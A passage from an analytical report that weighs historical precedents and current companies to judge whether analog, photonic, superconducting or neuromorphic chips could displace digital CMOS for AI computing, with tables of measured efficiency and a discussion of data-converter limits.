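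By the same arithmetic, a challenger that starts ahead but improves slowly can lose its lead. IBM expected Josephson logic to be about three times as fast as bipolar silicon at launch. An incumbent that doubles its performance every 18 months closes a threefold gap in less than two and a half years if the challenger does not improve.

IBM's switch to CMOS mainframes did not require customers to replace their software. Slegel and Averill note that the new machines remained compatible with the System/360, which IBM had introduced in 1964. CMOS thus replaced the transistors without changing the digital computer built from them.

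### GPUs and flash memory

The two most recent replacements are less complete. GPUs were originally built for computer graphics, which repeats the same arithmetic for millions of pixels. Etiemble dates their first use in scientific computing to the early 2000s. By then they offered about ten times the peak arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth of an ordinary processor, or CPU. To use them, programmers had to split a calculation into many small parallel pieces, learn a special programming interface, and manage data transfers between the CPU and the GPU.

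Neural networks suited GPUs because their matrix multiplications also repeat one simple operation many times. In 2012 a network called AlexNet, trained on two gaming GPUs, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Within a few years GPUs became the standard hardware for training large networks, and by November 2021 seven of the world's ten fastest supercomputers used them. CPUs continued to do other work, and Etiemble describes the GPU as a coprocessor that cannot replace the CPU.

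Toshiba developed flash memory in the 1980s. Flash cells wear out after a limited number of writes, and a byte of flash has generally cost several times as much as a byte on a hard disk. But flash is faster to read because it has no moving parts. A disk spinning at 7,200 revolutions per minute takes an average of 4.2 milliseconds just to turn to the right place, while flash can typically deliver data in about a tenth of a millisecond.

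Flash memory's first large markets were cameras, phones and music players. Every disk drive needs a motor and a moving arm, however little it stores, so flash was cheaper for small amounts of data even though each byte cost more. Most laptops switched to flash during the 2010s, roughly 30 years after its introduction, but large data centres still keep most of their data on hard disks.

### Which of these are fair precedents?

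A new device made of new materials has replaced the main logic device in computers only a few times. Vacuum tubes replaced relays, germanium transistors replaced tubes, and silicon transistors replaced germanium ones. These are the closest precedents for superconducting and photonic computing, but the most recent happened more than 60 years ago. The industry had invested far less in germanium then than chipmakers have invested in silicon today.

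The shift from bipolar chips to CMOS is a precedent for adopting a new circuit made from a familiar material, since both used silicon and many of the same production methods. Memory chips and flash replaced other physical technologies, but both are silicon electronics. Their success is evidence that the silicon industry can take over markets, but it is a poor guide to how easily another technology could replace silicon.

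The GPU changed computer architecture but kept digital CMOS and its factories. Etiemble lists an AMD processor with 39.5 billion transistors and an NVIDIA GPU with 54 billion, both made with the same generation of manufacturing technology. The GPU's success shows that buyers will adopt a specialised chip and rewrite their software if the gain is large enough, which helps the case for any challenger designed to take over matrix multiplication. It doesn't show that hardware based on new physics can succeed, because GPU makers never had to make an unfamiliar device reliable or build an industry to produce it.

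Analog in-memory computing has no close precedent among the six, because all the winning logic technologies kept digital arithmetic. The nearest historical change went the other way, when digital computers replaced analog ones. Mody points out that analog computers stayed in use alongside digital computers for longer than older histories indicated, and outperformed digital computers in some applications.

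The estimated chance that the next challenger succeeds depends heavily on how many of these cases belong in the reference class. Adding all six to the twelve failed programmes counted earlier gives six successes in 18 attempts, and a chance of 7/20, or 35%, by Laplace's rule. Counting only the tube-to-transistor and germanium-to-silicon changes as successes gives 3/16, or 19%. Both figures are too high because they leave out forgotten failures, including any failed rivals of tubes and germanium. If there were 40 failures and two successes, the chance would be 3/44, or 7%.

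The timing also suggests that replacing the main device has become harder. Computers changed their main logic device or its material four times between the mid-1940s and about 1990, if the move to CMOS counts, or about once every 11 years. At that average rate, the probability of going 36 years without another change would be only about 4%, so the rate has probably slowed since 1990.

### What did the winners have that the losers lacked?

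Fowler argued that any successor to silicon must be as good as silicon in most properties and distinctly better in at least one. Etiemble's rule is that a new technology needs a tenfold advantage in performance, but he allows that one without it can still succeed through lower cost, smaller size, lower power and greater potential for further shrinking, as MOS did.

The historical cases suggest four features that might separate winners from losers. The table scores the six winners and five of the better-documented losers. The scores are judgements made in hindsight.

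| Technology | Paying market outside general computing | Could use existing factories | Incumbent near a physical limit | Became cheaper per function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Winners** | | | | |
| Transistor | Yes: hearing aids, radios | No | Yes: heat, short-lived tubes | Yes, later |
| Silicon transistor | Yes: military equipment | Partly | Yes: leakage, temperature | Yes, later |
| Memory chip | Partly: military | Yes | No | Yes |
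| CMOS | Yes: watches, calculators | Yes | Yes: heat | Yes |
| GPU | Yes: video games | Yes | Yes: clock speed | Yes |
| Flash memory | Yes: cameras, phones | Yes | Partly: access time | Only in small devices |
| **Losers** | | | | |
| Tunnel-diode logic | Yes: microwave amplifiers | Partly | No | No |
| IBM's Josephson logic | No | No | Yes: heat | No |
| Cray's gallium arsenide | Yes: radar, radio | No | Yes: heat | No |
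| AT&T's optical computer | No | No | No | No |
| Intel's ETANN | No | Yes | No | No |

Developers of the successful technologies earned income and gained experience in another market before computer makers needed their products. That market helped most when its customers paid for the same improvements that computers required. Hearing aid makers needed reliable transistors that could be mass-produced, and gamers paid for faster parallel arithmetic. Gallium arsenide also had a good market in radar and radio, but those customers wanted a few excellent transistors and had little reason to pay for millions on one chip.

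Four of the six winners could use existing factories, which saved them the cost of building an industry. The transistor succeeded without this advantage, but electronics was then a much smaller business and a new production line cost far less. ETANN had the advantage and still failed, so compatibility with existing factories makes a technology cheaper to try but doesn't make the product useful.

When a technology reaches a physical limit, any of its rivals may replace it. IBM's Josephson team was right that heat would eventually stop progress in bipolar silicon, but CMOS replaced it instead of Josephson devices. Limits are also hard to recognise in advance. Fowler recalls that in the early 1970s engineers thought it unlikely that optical lithography could print with wavelengths shorter than 1,000 nanometres, yet by 1997 factories were using 248 nanometres. A technology can also be replaced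 before it reaches a limit, as magnetic-core memory was still getting cheaper when memory chips replaced it.

Cost per function best separates the challengers that succeeded from those that failed, but low cost is partly a result of success. Large sales pay for better factories and spread their cost over more chips, so the price falls after customers arrive as well as before. The 1103 got both benefits. A forecaster can't know a challenger's eventual cost, but can check whether its price and performance are already improving faster than those of digital chips.

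The winners were also on sale for years before they took over. Memory chips took about five years, the transistor and silicon took six to eight, and CMOS took more than 20 to reach the largest computers. If these intervals are a guide, a technology that will win a large share of AI computing by 2035 should already be on sale somewhere, or about to be.

### The danger of finding a pattern

With only eleven cases, a meaningless feature can appear to separate winners from losers. If a coin toss decided whether each technology had a feature, there would be about a 2% chance that at least five of the six winners and at most one of the five losers had it. A researcher who tried 20 such features would have a 34% chance of finding at least one that separates the groups this well, and one who tried 50 would have about a 65% chance. The history of computing offers many more than 50 features to try,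 including the nationality of the inventor and the size of the sponsor.

Of the four features in the table, only cost per function separates the groups this clearly. How well the other three separate them depends on borderline scores. For instance, the score for memory chips in the first column depends on whether a military memory counts as outside general computing. Someone who wanted a feature to separate the groups could score each borderline case to fit.

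A better test would be to score technologies before their outcomes were known, but hardly anyone did this systematically. The 1981 IBM paper is the nearest substitute among these cases. It contained the relevant facts about field-effect transistors, including their higher density, simpler manufacturing and lower energy per operation, but still assigned them to low-cost products. The device it named for a future era was cancelled two years later.

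The features deserve some weight because each has a plausible mechanism: sales pay for improvement, and new factories cost money. But the features were chosen after the fact from a handful of cases, so they can justify adjusting a forecast somewhat from the base rate, but not replacing the base rate.

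## Where do analog, photonic, superconducting and neuromorphic companies stand today?

Few of these companies sell a processor that does its arithmetic outside digital CMOS. That matters for a forecast to 2035 because, in earlier transitions, the winning technologies had been on sale for years before they took over. Company announcements also mix figures from simulations of planned chips, measurements of laboratory chips, and products that customers have bought. Many of the most striking figures are only targets.

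### EnCharge's analog card

EnCharge AI, which grew out of research at Princeton University, makes analog in-memory computing chips. Intel's ETANN suffered from variation between cells. EnCharge uses capacitors, whose behaviour depends on their shape, which fabs can control very precisely. In *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, Peddie (2026) reports that its chief executive, Naveen Verma, says a 2017 breakthrough in his Princeton laboratory solved the noise problem with devices that ordinary fabs such as TSMC's can make.

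EnCharge AI announced its EN100 chip in May 2025 for laptops, workstations and other small devices. The company rates the chip at more than 200 trillion operations per second (TOPS) and says it draws about 8.25 watts on a card that fits a laptop.

The efficiency figure depends on how much of the card it covers. For matrix multiplication alone, Verma cites 150 TOPS per watt in publicly reported chips, which he says is 15 to 30 times better than digital. EnCharge AI's product page, *EN100*, gives up to 40 TOPS per watt for the processor cores at 8 bits. Peddie divides the rated speed by the power of the whole card and gets about 24. Data movement, memory and control account for the difference.

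If the 150 figure applied to the EN100, matrix multiplication would use only about 1.3 of the card's 8.25 watts. Eliminating that power use would raise the card's efficiency from 24 to just 29 TOPS per watt, so any large gain would have to come from its digital parts and memory rather than from better analog arithmetic.

Memory also limits speed. In-memory computing avoids moving weights only if they stay in the computing arrays, but large language models are too big for that. The EN100 keeps them in 32 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which it can read at up to 68 gigabytes a second. When a model writes text for one user, the chip has to read all the weights once for each token (a word or part of a word), so

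tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the weights

Peddie calculates that a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights can produce at most about 10 tokens a second. A larger card with four chips would reach about 8 tokens a second on a model with 70 billion 4-bit weights. If several users were served at once, the hardware could reuse each weight after loading it, but a laptop usually serves one person.

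Some digital chips already reach similar efficiency. Moyer's *Axelera Offers 210 TOPS For The Edge* describes Axelera's Metis chip, which computes inside its memory using only digital logic. It is rated at 210 TOPS, typically draws less than 10 watts, and was expected to enter production in the second quarter of 2024. The ratings may not be strictly comparable, since Peddie notes that EnCharge has not stated the data type behind its 200 TOPS. Even so, a 15- to 30-fold advantage in the multiplier has shrunk to rough equality in the finished product.

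EnCharge has filled one early-access programme and announced another. By November 2026 it had not published a price, a shipping date, customer names or benchmark results, and Peddie treats the chip as not yet in volume production.

### Mythic and other chips that compute in memory

Mythic, founded in 2012, stores weights as charge in flash memory cells, much as ETANN did. It announced a chip for cameras and other small devices in 2021, ran out of money in late 2022 and survived through a small funding round in 2023. It has since appointed a new chief executive and raised $125 million. In May 2026 it bought Videantis, a German firm whose digital processor designs are in more than 25 million chips, according to Mythic (2026). *Mythic and Videantis* (Harold, 2026) describes the result as a combination of analog and digital computing, so only part of the company's work would count towards a shift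 away from digital CMOS.

Mythic claims that its technology is 100 times as energy efficient as GPUs, but its announcement doesn't name the workload or digital chip used for the comparison. Its most prominent customer, Honda, will license the technology and use it to develop a chip for cars. In their joint announcement, Honda and Mythic describe future cars with more than 100,000 TOPS. At the EN100's rated efficiency, that would take about 4 kilowatts. The companies expect to test the first prototypes in vehicles in the late 2020s or early 2030s and to start production after that. Honda's own statement (Honda, 2026) is more cautious. It describes the work as research and says the investment lets Honda respond flexibly to changes in technology. Honda also continues to develop digital processors.

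TetraMem, a Silicon Valley company, stores each weight in a resistive memory cell as one of many levels of electrical resistance. Evertiq's *TetraMem announces 22nm RRAM analog IMC SoC milestone* (2026) reports that TSMC has manufactured the company's MLX200 chip and that the chip has passed initial tests. TetraMem planned to send samples to customers in the second half of 2026, mainly for voice processing, wearable devices and sensors.

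In October 2026 TetraMem finished designing a denser chip, the MLX300, and sent it for manufacture (tape-out). *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) gives the chip's target efficiency as more than 50 to 80 TOPS per watt. The MLX300 can hold 64 million 4-bit weights, so a language model with 7 billion weights would need about 110 chips. The MLX300 is therefore better suited to speech recognition in earphones than to data centres.

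The AX100, an analog chip from the Chinese company Anatrix, solves matrix equations, whereas most analog AI chips multiply a known matrix by a known vector. To solve a matrix equation, the chip must find the vector that gives a known result when multiplied by a known matrix. It represents the equation as a circuit and reads the answer when the circuit settles. Solving such equations takes a digital chip a long series of steps, which is one reason most AI training avoids it.

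Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world's first fully integrated analog chip* reports that Anatrix's AX100 solved a matrix equation in under 100 nanoseconds in the company's tests. In experiments with two AI models, the method cut the computation needed to update the weights by 92% and 56%. These savings apply to one part of training, not the whole run, and the report doesn't name a digital chip for comparison. Anatrix says the AX100 can be made on mature production lines.

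The most thoroughly documented analog result comes from IBM. In 2023 a team there reported in *Nature* on a research chip that stored weights in 35 million phase-change memory cells, which change resistance when heated. Five of these chips held the 45 million weights of a speech-recognition network and came close to the accuracy of the same network in software. The accuracy was measured on real hardware with a standard AI task, but IBM has not turned the chip into a product.

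### Chips that let physics do the calculation

Some companies want to replace multiplication itself with a physical process. Unconventional AI, led by Naveen Rao, who previously sold an AI chip company to Intel, builds on oscillators, which are circuits that repeat a cycle. When oscillators influence one another, their phases, or positions within the cycle, shift. In the standard version of this model, named after the Japanese physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto, each phase θᵢ changes at the rate

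dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here ωᵢ is the oscillator's natural frequency and Kᵢⱼ is how strongly oscillator j pulls on oscillator i. These strengths can serve as a neural network's weights.

In June 2026 the company released an image generator called Un-0 that works this way. It starts a set of oscillators at random phases, lets them interact and decodes the final phases into a picture. It ran as a software simulation on conventional hardware. The company expects a real oscillator chip to save energy because its circuits would settle by themselves.

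Unconventional AI's Un-0 shows that a network of simulated oscillators can learn to generate recognisable images, but not that it can match current image generators. The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model* is too generous in reporting that Un-0's results are on par with established generators such as Stable Diffusion. The company's own description, *Un-0*, lists two versions, which make images of 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 pixels. The first Stable Diffusion model, released in 2022, made images of 512 by 512 pixels, which have 64 times as many pixels as those from the larger Un-0 version.

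The thousandfold energy saving that the company hopes for is a projection, and Rao describes it as something the company is "chasing". The figure has appeared widely in headlines, including that of Shepherd (2026), *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*.

Nellis reported in October that Unconventional AI had developed its first test chip and was close to completing a second (*Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development*), but he gives no measurements from the test chip. Rao had expected three years of research and five years to a product, and he said that AI tools had sped up the work. He bought NeuReality for its engineers, who have experience finishing and delivering chips. According to Globes' *Energy efficient chip co Unconventional AI buys Israel's NeuReality*, nobody has yet deployed this kind of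 analog circuit commercially.

Normal Computing calls its approach thermodynamic computing. Digital chips spend energy suppressing random fluctuations in their circuits, while Normal wants to use those fluctuations in the calculation. This could suit diffusion models, which generate images by gradually turning random noise into a picture.

Normal created its CN101 chip in June 2025 and ran the first successful test that August, according to ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026). ARIA is a British government research agency that pays for part of the work, so it isn't a neutral source, but it acknowledges that a thousandfold gain in efficiency is a target for later chips. It also says it is unclear how far the approach can scale or whether it will work across different models. ARIA is spending £50 million on a testbed for new AI hardware, which could allow someone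 other than the manufacturer to test claims about a chip. Most claims in this field haven't been tested that way.

### Processors that compute with light

Neurophos, based in Texas, is developing a photonic processor for data centres as an alternative to GPUs. The modulators that control light in such a processor are usually much larger than transistors. Neurophos says it has shrunk them to about a thousandth of a millimetre and can fit more than a million on one chip.

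In January 2026 the business news site Verdict reported that Neurophos had raised $110 million to deliver its first complete system, including early hardware for developers. One investor referred to a "working proof of concept". The announcement claims higher performance and better energy efficiency than GPUs but gives no test results, so outsiders cannot check the claim against the company's test chip.

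In April 2025, Lightmatter researchers described in *Nature* a photonic processor that ran networks for image recognition, language and video games with accuracy close to that of 32-bit digital arithmetic. This was an important step because imprecision had been a main objection to computing with light. The processor performed 65.5 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format and used about 80 watts, including the light, or roughly 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt. NVIDIA's H100 GPU, on sale since 2022, is rated at about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt. Both figures are peak ratings and the number formats differ, but the photonic processor clearly had no efficiency advantage yet.

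Lightelligence, a Shanghai company founded in 2017, has come closest to a commercial business in photonic computing. Its PACE 2 card combines a photonic unit for matrix multiplication with electronic circuits. The market research firm Frost & Sullivan ranked the company first in the world by total shipments of optical computing chips, according to KrASIA's *Lightelligence nears Hong Kong IPO with optical AI infrastructure push*. Few other companies ship such chips, so ranking first does not require large shipments.

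### The move from computing to interconnect

Most of Lightelligence's revenue comes from optical interconnect, which does not count towards a hardware shift. In 2025 the company had revenue of RMB 106 million (about $15.5 million), of which RMB 75.6 million came from products that link processors within a single server or tightly connected group. According to a machine-generated summary published with Caixin's *Optical Interconnect Maker Lightelligence Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026), all interconnect products together made up 79.2% of revenue, or about RMB 84 million, which leaves about RMB 22 million for computing.

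*曦智科技上半年收入同比增长284% 迈入大规模商用交付加速阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese news service Xinhua Finance, gives the results for the first half of 2026. The sources can be compared, although the 2025 split below is calculated from percentages.

| Period | Total revenue (RMB million) | Interconnect | Optical computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 20.8 | 16.2 | 4.6 |
| All of 2025 | 106 | about 84 | about 22 |
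| First half of 2026 | 79.8 | 60.7 | 19.1 |

Optical computing revenue was RMB 19.1 million (about $2.8 million) in the first half of 2026, a tiny amount for AI hardware. That was 313% more than a year earlier, but the table implies that revenue was already about RMB 17 million in the second half of 2025, so it grew only about 10% between the two halves. Orders may be uneven over the year, and both comparisons rest on a small number of sales. Xinhua Finance reports that customers have bought PACE 2 both as single cards and in clusters, and that some use it outside data centres.

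The interconnect business has gone further. Lightelligence's optical switching system is in commercial use in a cluster of 2,000 GPUs. But the company had only 1.4% of China's market for this kind of link in 2025, compared with Huawei's 98.4%, according to the Caixin summary.

Several other companies have also moved from processors to optical links or switches. Lightmatter set out to build photonic processors and now mainly offers optical links between chips. In 2022, Celestial AI was planning an AI processor built around optical links. It later concentrated on the links, and the chipmaker Marvell agreed to buy it in December 2025. Salience Labs, a British company founded to compute with light, now develops optical switches for data centres. *Salience Labs raises $125M* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company demonstrated a 64-port switch in September 2026. The investment arms of the digital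 chipmakers Intel and AMD took part in its latest funding round.

The move makes good technical and commercial sense. A link only has to carry bits, so small errors in brightness don't matter, whereas a photonic processor needs many accurate levels of brightness and data converters at both ends. A link also makes customers' existing GPUs more useful, while a company selling photonic processors has to persuade customers to replace those GPUs. Salience's chief executive, Vaysh Kewada, argues that the links in AI clusters have fallen behind the processors, which leaves expensive chips waiting for data. The skills also transfer easily. KrASIA reports that more than half of Lightelligence's patents apply to both interconnect and computing.

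Some newer companies start with interconnect. Volantis plans to use light to connect AI chips to their memory, with lasers made of gallium arsenide, the material used in Cray's last computer. The company's performance figures are design goals, and it plans to make its first deliveries in 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Volantis raises $88M for a photonic memory layer built for AI inference*).

Interconnect sales could eventually help photonic computing by funding better lasers, modulators and manufacturing, as hearing aid sales helped the transistor. But interconnect customers pay for fast, reliable transmission, not accurate arithmetic, so for now their purchases do as little for photonic computing as the radar market did for gallium arsenide computers. Investment in photonics is therefore currently a poor measure of progress in photonic computing.

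### Superconducting designs

Work on superconducting logic is at an earlier stage. Imec, a Belgian research institute, has designed circuits from niobium titanium nitride, which tolerates the temperatures of ordinary chip manufacturing better than the niobium that Japan's Josephson programme used. Its researchers have published projections for a complete superconducting AI computer, based on simulations and measurements of individual components. These projections can't show whether a large chip will work, and IBM's cache and the small junction counts of the C3 programme are reasons for caution.

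Snowcap Compute, a US start-up that wants to sell superconducting computers for AI, came out of secrecy in June 2025 with $23 million and Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, as chairman. It projected that its chips would deliver about 25 times the performance per watt of the best existing ones, including the energy for cooling. That is a quarter of the hundredfold advantage that supporters of C3 expected after cooling. Snowcap planned to have a first, basic chip by the end of 2026, with full systems later.

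### Neuromorphic chips are mostly digital

Researchers can use the best-known neuromorphic hardware, but most of it is digital CMOS. In 2024 Intel installed 1,152 of its Loihi 2 research chips at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, in a system called Hala Point with 1.15 billion artificial neurons. SpiNNcloud, a German company, sells machines that simulate networks of neurons on large numbers of small conventional processors, and Sandia has one as well. Both machines are digital CMOS, so neither counts towards a hardware shift.

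IBM's NorthPole has the most impressive results. Like the brain, it keeps memory next to computation, but it calculates with ordinary low-precision numbers instead of the brief pulses used by earlier neuromorphic chips. In 2023 IBM researchers reported in *Science* that it processed 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with a comparable generation of manufacturing technology, when both ran the standard image-recognition network ResNet-50. It also returned results 22 times as fast.

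NorthPole gets much of this advantage by storing the whole network in 224 megabytes of on-chip memory. Larger models need several chips, and in 2024 IBM spread a language model with 3 billion weights over 16 cards. The GPU comparison is also several years old.

NorthPole weakens the case for the challengers because it achieved a large gain in efficiency by rearranging digital circuits, which existing fabs could make and which need no data converters. Axelera's chip takes the same approach. An analog or photonic processor therefore has to beat specialised digital chips, not just GPUs.

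### The best measured results

The table gives the strongest result on a real AI task in each family. The comparison with a named digital chip in the last row comes from NorthPole, which is itself digital. The analog and photonic results compare only accuracy, so they show that the hardware can run useful networks but not that it runs them faster or more cheaply than a digital chip.

| Family | Result | Evidence | Compared with | Date |
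|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog | Five IBM research chips ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights | Measured on chips | Accuracy of the same network in software | August 2023 |
| Photonic | Lightmatter's processor ran image, language and game-playing networks at 65.5 trillion operations a second | Measured on a chip | Accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic | April 2025 |
| Superconducting | No result on an AI task from imec or Snowcap, only projections for future systems | Simulated or projected | Existing digital chips in general | 2024–2025 |
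| Neuromorphic | IBM's NorthPole processed 25 times as many ResNet-50 images per joule | Measured on a chip, but fully digital | NVIDIA V100 GPU | October 2023 |

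## Do neural networks remove the reasons earlier challengers failed?

A Josephson or optical computer had to run any program and get every bit right. Hardware for neural networks has an easier task, because most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication and small errors often leave the final answer unchanged. Supporters of new AI hardware therefore argue that the old failures are poor precedents. In *The 80-Year Bet*, a podcast episode from an investor in Unconventional AI, Rao and Bornstein (2025) discuss why digital computing may be the wrong basis for AI, and contrast the brain's 20 watts with data centres that use 4% of US electricity. The brain shows that far lower power is possible, but not that any chip now in development can achieve it. To argue that new hardware will fare better than past challengers, supporters need more specific claims about how neural networks compute.

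### Networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic

Each output of a layer is a sum of many products, so random errors partly cancel. When a network labels images, the exact scores don't matter as long as the right label scores highest. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) notes that deep networks often work with about four bits of precision.

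The tunnel diode was ruled out because it lacked high gain, and neural networks weaken that objection. The cells of an analog array can do without high gain because they carry out one step of multiplying and adding. A data converter then turns the result into clean digital bits, which ordinary CMOS processes.

But digital chips also benefit from low precision. A digital multiplier for two b-bit numbers needs roughly b² small circuits, so going from 8 bits to 4 removes about three-quarters of them. NVIDIA rates its H200 GPU at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second at 700 watts, assuming the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. Without that assumption the rating halves, which works out to about 2.8 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS per watt), twice the chip's 16-bit efficiency. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, the company's account of its photonic processor, acknowledges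 that AI computing has already moved from 32-bit numbers to formats as small as 4 bits.

A 4-bit digital chip is also more accurate than a 4-bit analog one. The digital chip rounds the inputs and weights but adds up their products exactly. An analog array rounds the sum as well, and its cells introduce further errors. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) simulated the effect for arrays of resistive memory with 6-bit converters, one day after programming. Accuracy fell from 74.4% to 27.0% for the language model Phi-4 on a set of benchmarks, and from 84.5% to 37.4% for an image-recognition model.

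Karfakis and Gupta recovered most of the loss without retraining. They subtracted the average input, which a digital circuit can account for in advance, and mixed the remaining values so that a few large ones no longer used up the converter's range. A digital circuit then reversed the mixing. With these changes, Phi-4 scored 72.2% and the image model 82.9%. Real chips may do worse than simulated ones, but the result suggests that software can correct much of the error.

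The usual remedy is to train the model to tolerate the hardware's errors, which takes more computation. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, found that off-the-shelf language models did not match 4-bit performance on analog in-memory hardware. According to Karfakis and Gupta, Büchel's team solved this by training the models on billions of tokens. A company that sells analog chips would have to do something similar for every model its customers want to run, unless methods like Karfakis and Gupta's work on real hardware.

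### Why data converters cost so much

An analog-to-digital converter measures a voltage and outputs the nearest of 2ᵇ levels, where b is its precision in bits. Each extra bit halves the distance between levels, so the converter has to measure twice as finely.

Thermal noise sets a minimum energy for this. A converter typically stores the incoming voltage on a capacitor, and the random motion of electrons disturbs that voltage with a variance of kT/C, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and C the capacitance. If the converter covers a range V, its levels are V/2ᵇ apart, and rounding to the nearest one causes an error with a variance of (V/2ᵇ)²/12. To keep the noise no larger than the rounding error, the capacitor must satisfy

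C ≥ 12 × kT × 4ᵇ / V²

Charging the capacitor takes about C × V² of energy, which is at least 12 × kT × 4ᵇ for b bits, so each additional bit quadruples the minimum. At room temperature, the minimum is about 3 femtojoules (3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) for 8 bits and 800 femtojoules for 12 bits. At low precision, real converters use far more than the minimum because other circuits dominate, and their energy use grows more slowly, roughly doubling with each bit.

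Meyer and colleagues measured the same fourfold increase in work for about one extra bit of accuracy. Their processor's matrix products had an error of 19.4% in a single pass and 10.9% when averaged over four passes, a gain of slightly less than one bit.

Lower precision helps analog hardware because the energy its converters use rises steeply with each added bit. Going from 8 bits to 4 cuts a digital multiplier's circuitry fourfold, but it cuts a converter's energy about 16-fold if the energy doubles with each bit, and 256-fold if it quadruples. Lightmatter similarly describes the move to 4-bit AI as an opportunity for photonics, whose energy use it says rises exponentially with precision.

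The catch is that the converter reads a sum, which needs more bits than the numbers that went into it. Adding N products of a-bit inputs and w-bit weights exactly takes about

a + w + log₂N

bits. For 256 products of 4-bit numbers, that is 16 bits. A digital chip simply uses a wider register, but a 16-bit converter on every column of an analog array would cost far too much. Designers use perhaps 6 or 8 bits and accept the rounding, and that is one of the main sources of the errors Karfakis and Gupta simulated.

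Each column of the array shares one converter, so an n × n array performs n² multiplications with only n converters. Meyer and colleagues therefore expect their processor to become more efficient as the array grows. But doubling the number of rows adds one bit to the exact sum. If that bit doubles the converter's energy, the converter energy per multiplication stays the same, and if it quadruples the converter's energy, the energy per multiplication rises. So a larger array saves energy only if the network still works with a coarser sum.

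Designers have found some ways to reduce the overhead of conversion. Lightmatter amplifies the analog signal before conversion so that small differences survive a low-precision converter, at the risk of cutting off the largest values. It also gives each block of numbers a shared scale. EnCharge's capacitors make the cells more consistent, which reduces one source of error, but the array still has to convert its results.

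An advertised efficiency for an analog chip means little unless the precision is also given. *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip that can run the same array at several precisions. The chip reaches 1,023 TOPS per watt with 1-bit inputs, 2-bit weights and 1-bit outputs, but only 8.4 with 7-bit inputs, 4-bit weights and 7-bit outputs. The second setting multiplies 14 times as many pairs of bits per operation, but its efficiency is about 120 times lower.

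Photonic chips have the same conversion problem. *What is next for LLMs?*, a review of photonic hardware for language models, reports that converters took up more than half the chip in some designs. Conversion was also the main obstacle for AT&T's optical computer.

### What experiments with real networks have found

The photonic processor that Meyer and colleagues built at Heidelberg fits into a standard equipment rack and is programmed through PyTorch, a common AI framework. Small modulators on a silicon chip set the brightness of light beams to represent inputs and weights, and detectors add up the results. Running on this processor, a network recognised handwritten digits with 98.1% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a harder test using small colour photographs, a larger network reached 72.0% on 400 images. Its final layer was too large for the chip and had to be processed in pieces, which let systematic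 errors build up. Running only that layer digitally raised accuracy by 6 percentage points.

Meyer and colleagues estimate an efficiency of 0.022 TOPS per watt, less than a hundredth of the H200's 8-bit rating, even when that rating excludes the gain from skipping zeros. The estimate is for a single pass, in which the digit network was only 91% accurate. The accuracy results above come from averaging four passes. If power grows with the number of input and output channels, as they expect, matching the H200's efficiency would take an array of roughly 600 by 600. The prototype is 9 by 3, and the largest comparable array they cite is 32 by 32 and lacks the electronics for getting data in and out. Better converters would reduce the size needed.

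Lightmatter's processor is much closer to digital chips in both efficiency and accuracy, but it needs a great deal of CMOS. Lightmatter reports 50 billion transistors and one million photonic components across its six chips, compared with 54 billion transistors in an NVIDIA GPU from 2020. Each photonic component needs its own control circuit because it is sensitive to temperature. The 78 watts of electrical power that Lightmatter reports covers only the processor, and each server also contains two ordinary Intel processors.

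Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft avoid most conversions between analog and digital by keeping the signal analog. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* describes a machine in which light from 16 tiny LEDs passes through a display that holds the weights. Detectors add up the light, analog electronics apply the next step, and the signal goes around the loop every 20 nanoseconds until it settles. Only the settled values need converting to digital. On images of digits and clothing, the machine chose the same label as a digital simulation of itself 99.8% of the time.

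However, the optical part held only 256 weights, while the digital layers before and after it held about 12,700. The optics reused their weights in each of the roughly nine rounds the signal takes to settle, so they did about 15% of the multiplications. Kalinin and colleagues project 500 TOPS per watt for a future machine of 25 modules, compared with up to 4.5 for the latest GPUs. The projection assumes faster components than the prototype's LEDs and much closer integration of optics and electronics.

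The approach also needs networks that repeat the same layer until its output stops changing. These run about nine times slower than ordinary networks in digital simulation, so AI developers have little reason to train them at scale before the hardware exists.

The best evidence on the accuracy of analog in-memory computing comes from an IBM chip. *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* reports that a small language model running on a single chip scored an average of 1.8% lower on seven standard language tasks than it did with ordinary digital arithmetic. The memory cells drift after programming, which lowered accuracy by about 5% over 30 days. Recalibration reduced that loss to less than 1%.

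Published energy figures for this kind of hardware vary by a factor of more than 20,000, mostly because they cover different things. The table adds IBM's five speech-recognition chips from 2023. *Advanced Design for High-Performance and AI Chips*, a review article, puts the best of them at 12.4 TOPS per watt. But *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, the IBM team's paper, reports that the design left out digital cores and memory that a product would need.

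| Hardware | TOPS per watt | Basis | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photonic processor, Meyer and colleagues | 0.022 | Projected power | Repeated passes used in the accuracy tests |
| Photonic processor, Lightmatter | 0.8 (16-bit) | Reported power of the processor | Host processors in the server |
| Speech-recognition chips, IBM | 12.4 | Best of five chips | Digital cores and memory a product would need |
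| Optical computer, Kalinin and colleagues | 500 (8-bit) | Projection for a larger machine | Digital input and output layers |

The experiments that cover less of a working system have higher efficiency figures. None of them shows lower total energy use than a current digital chip running the same network.

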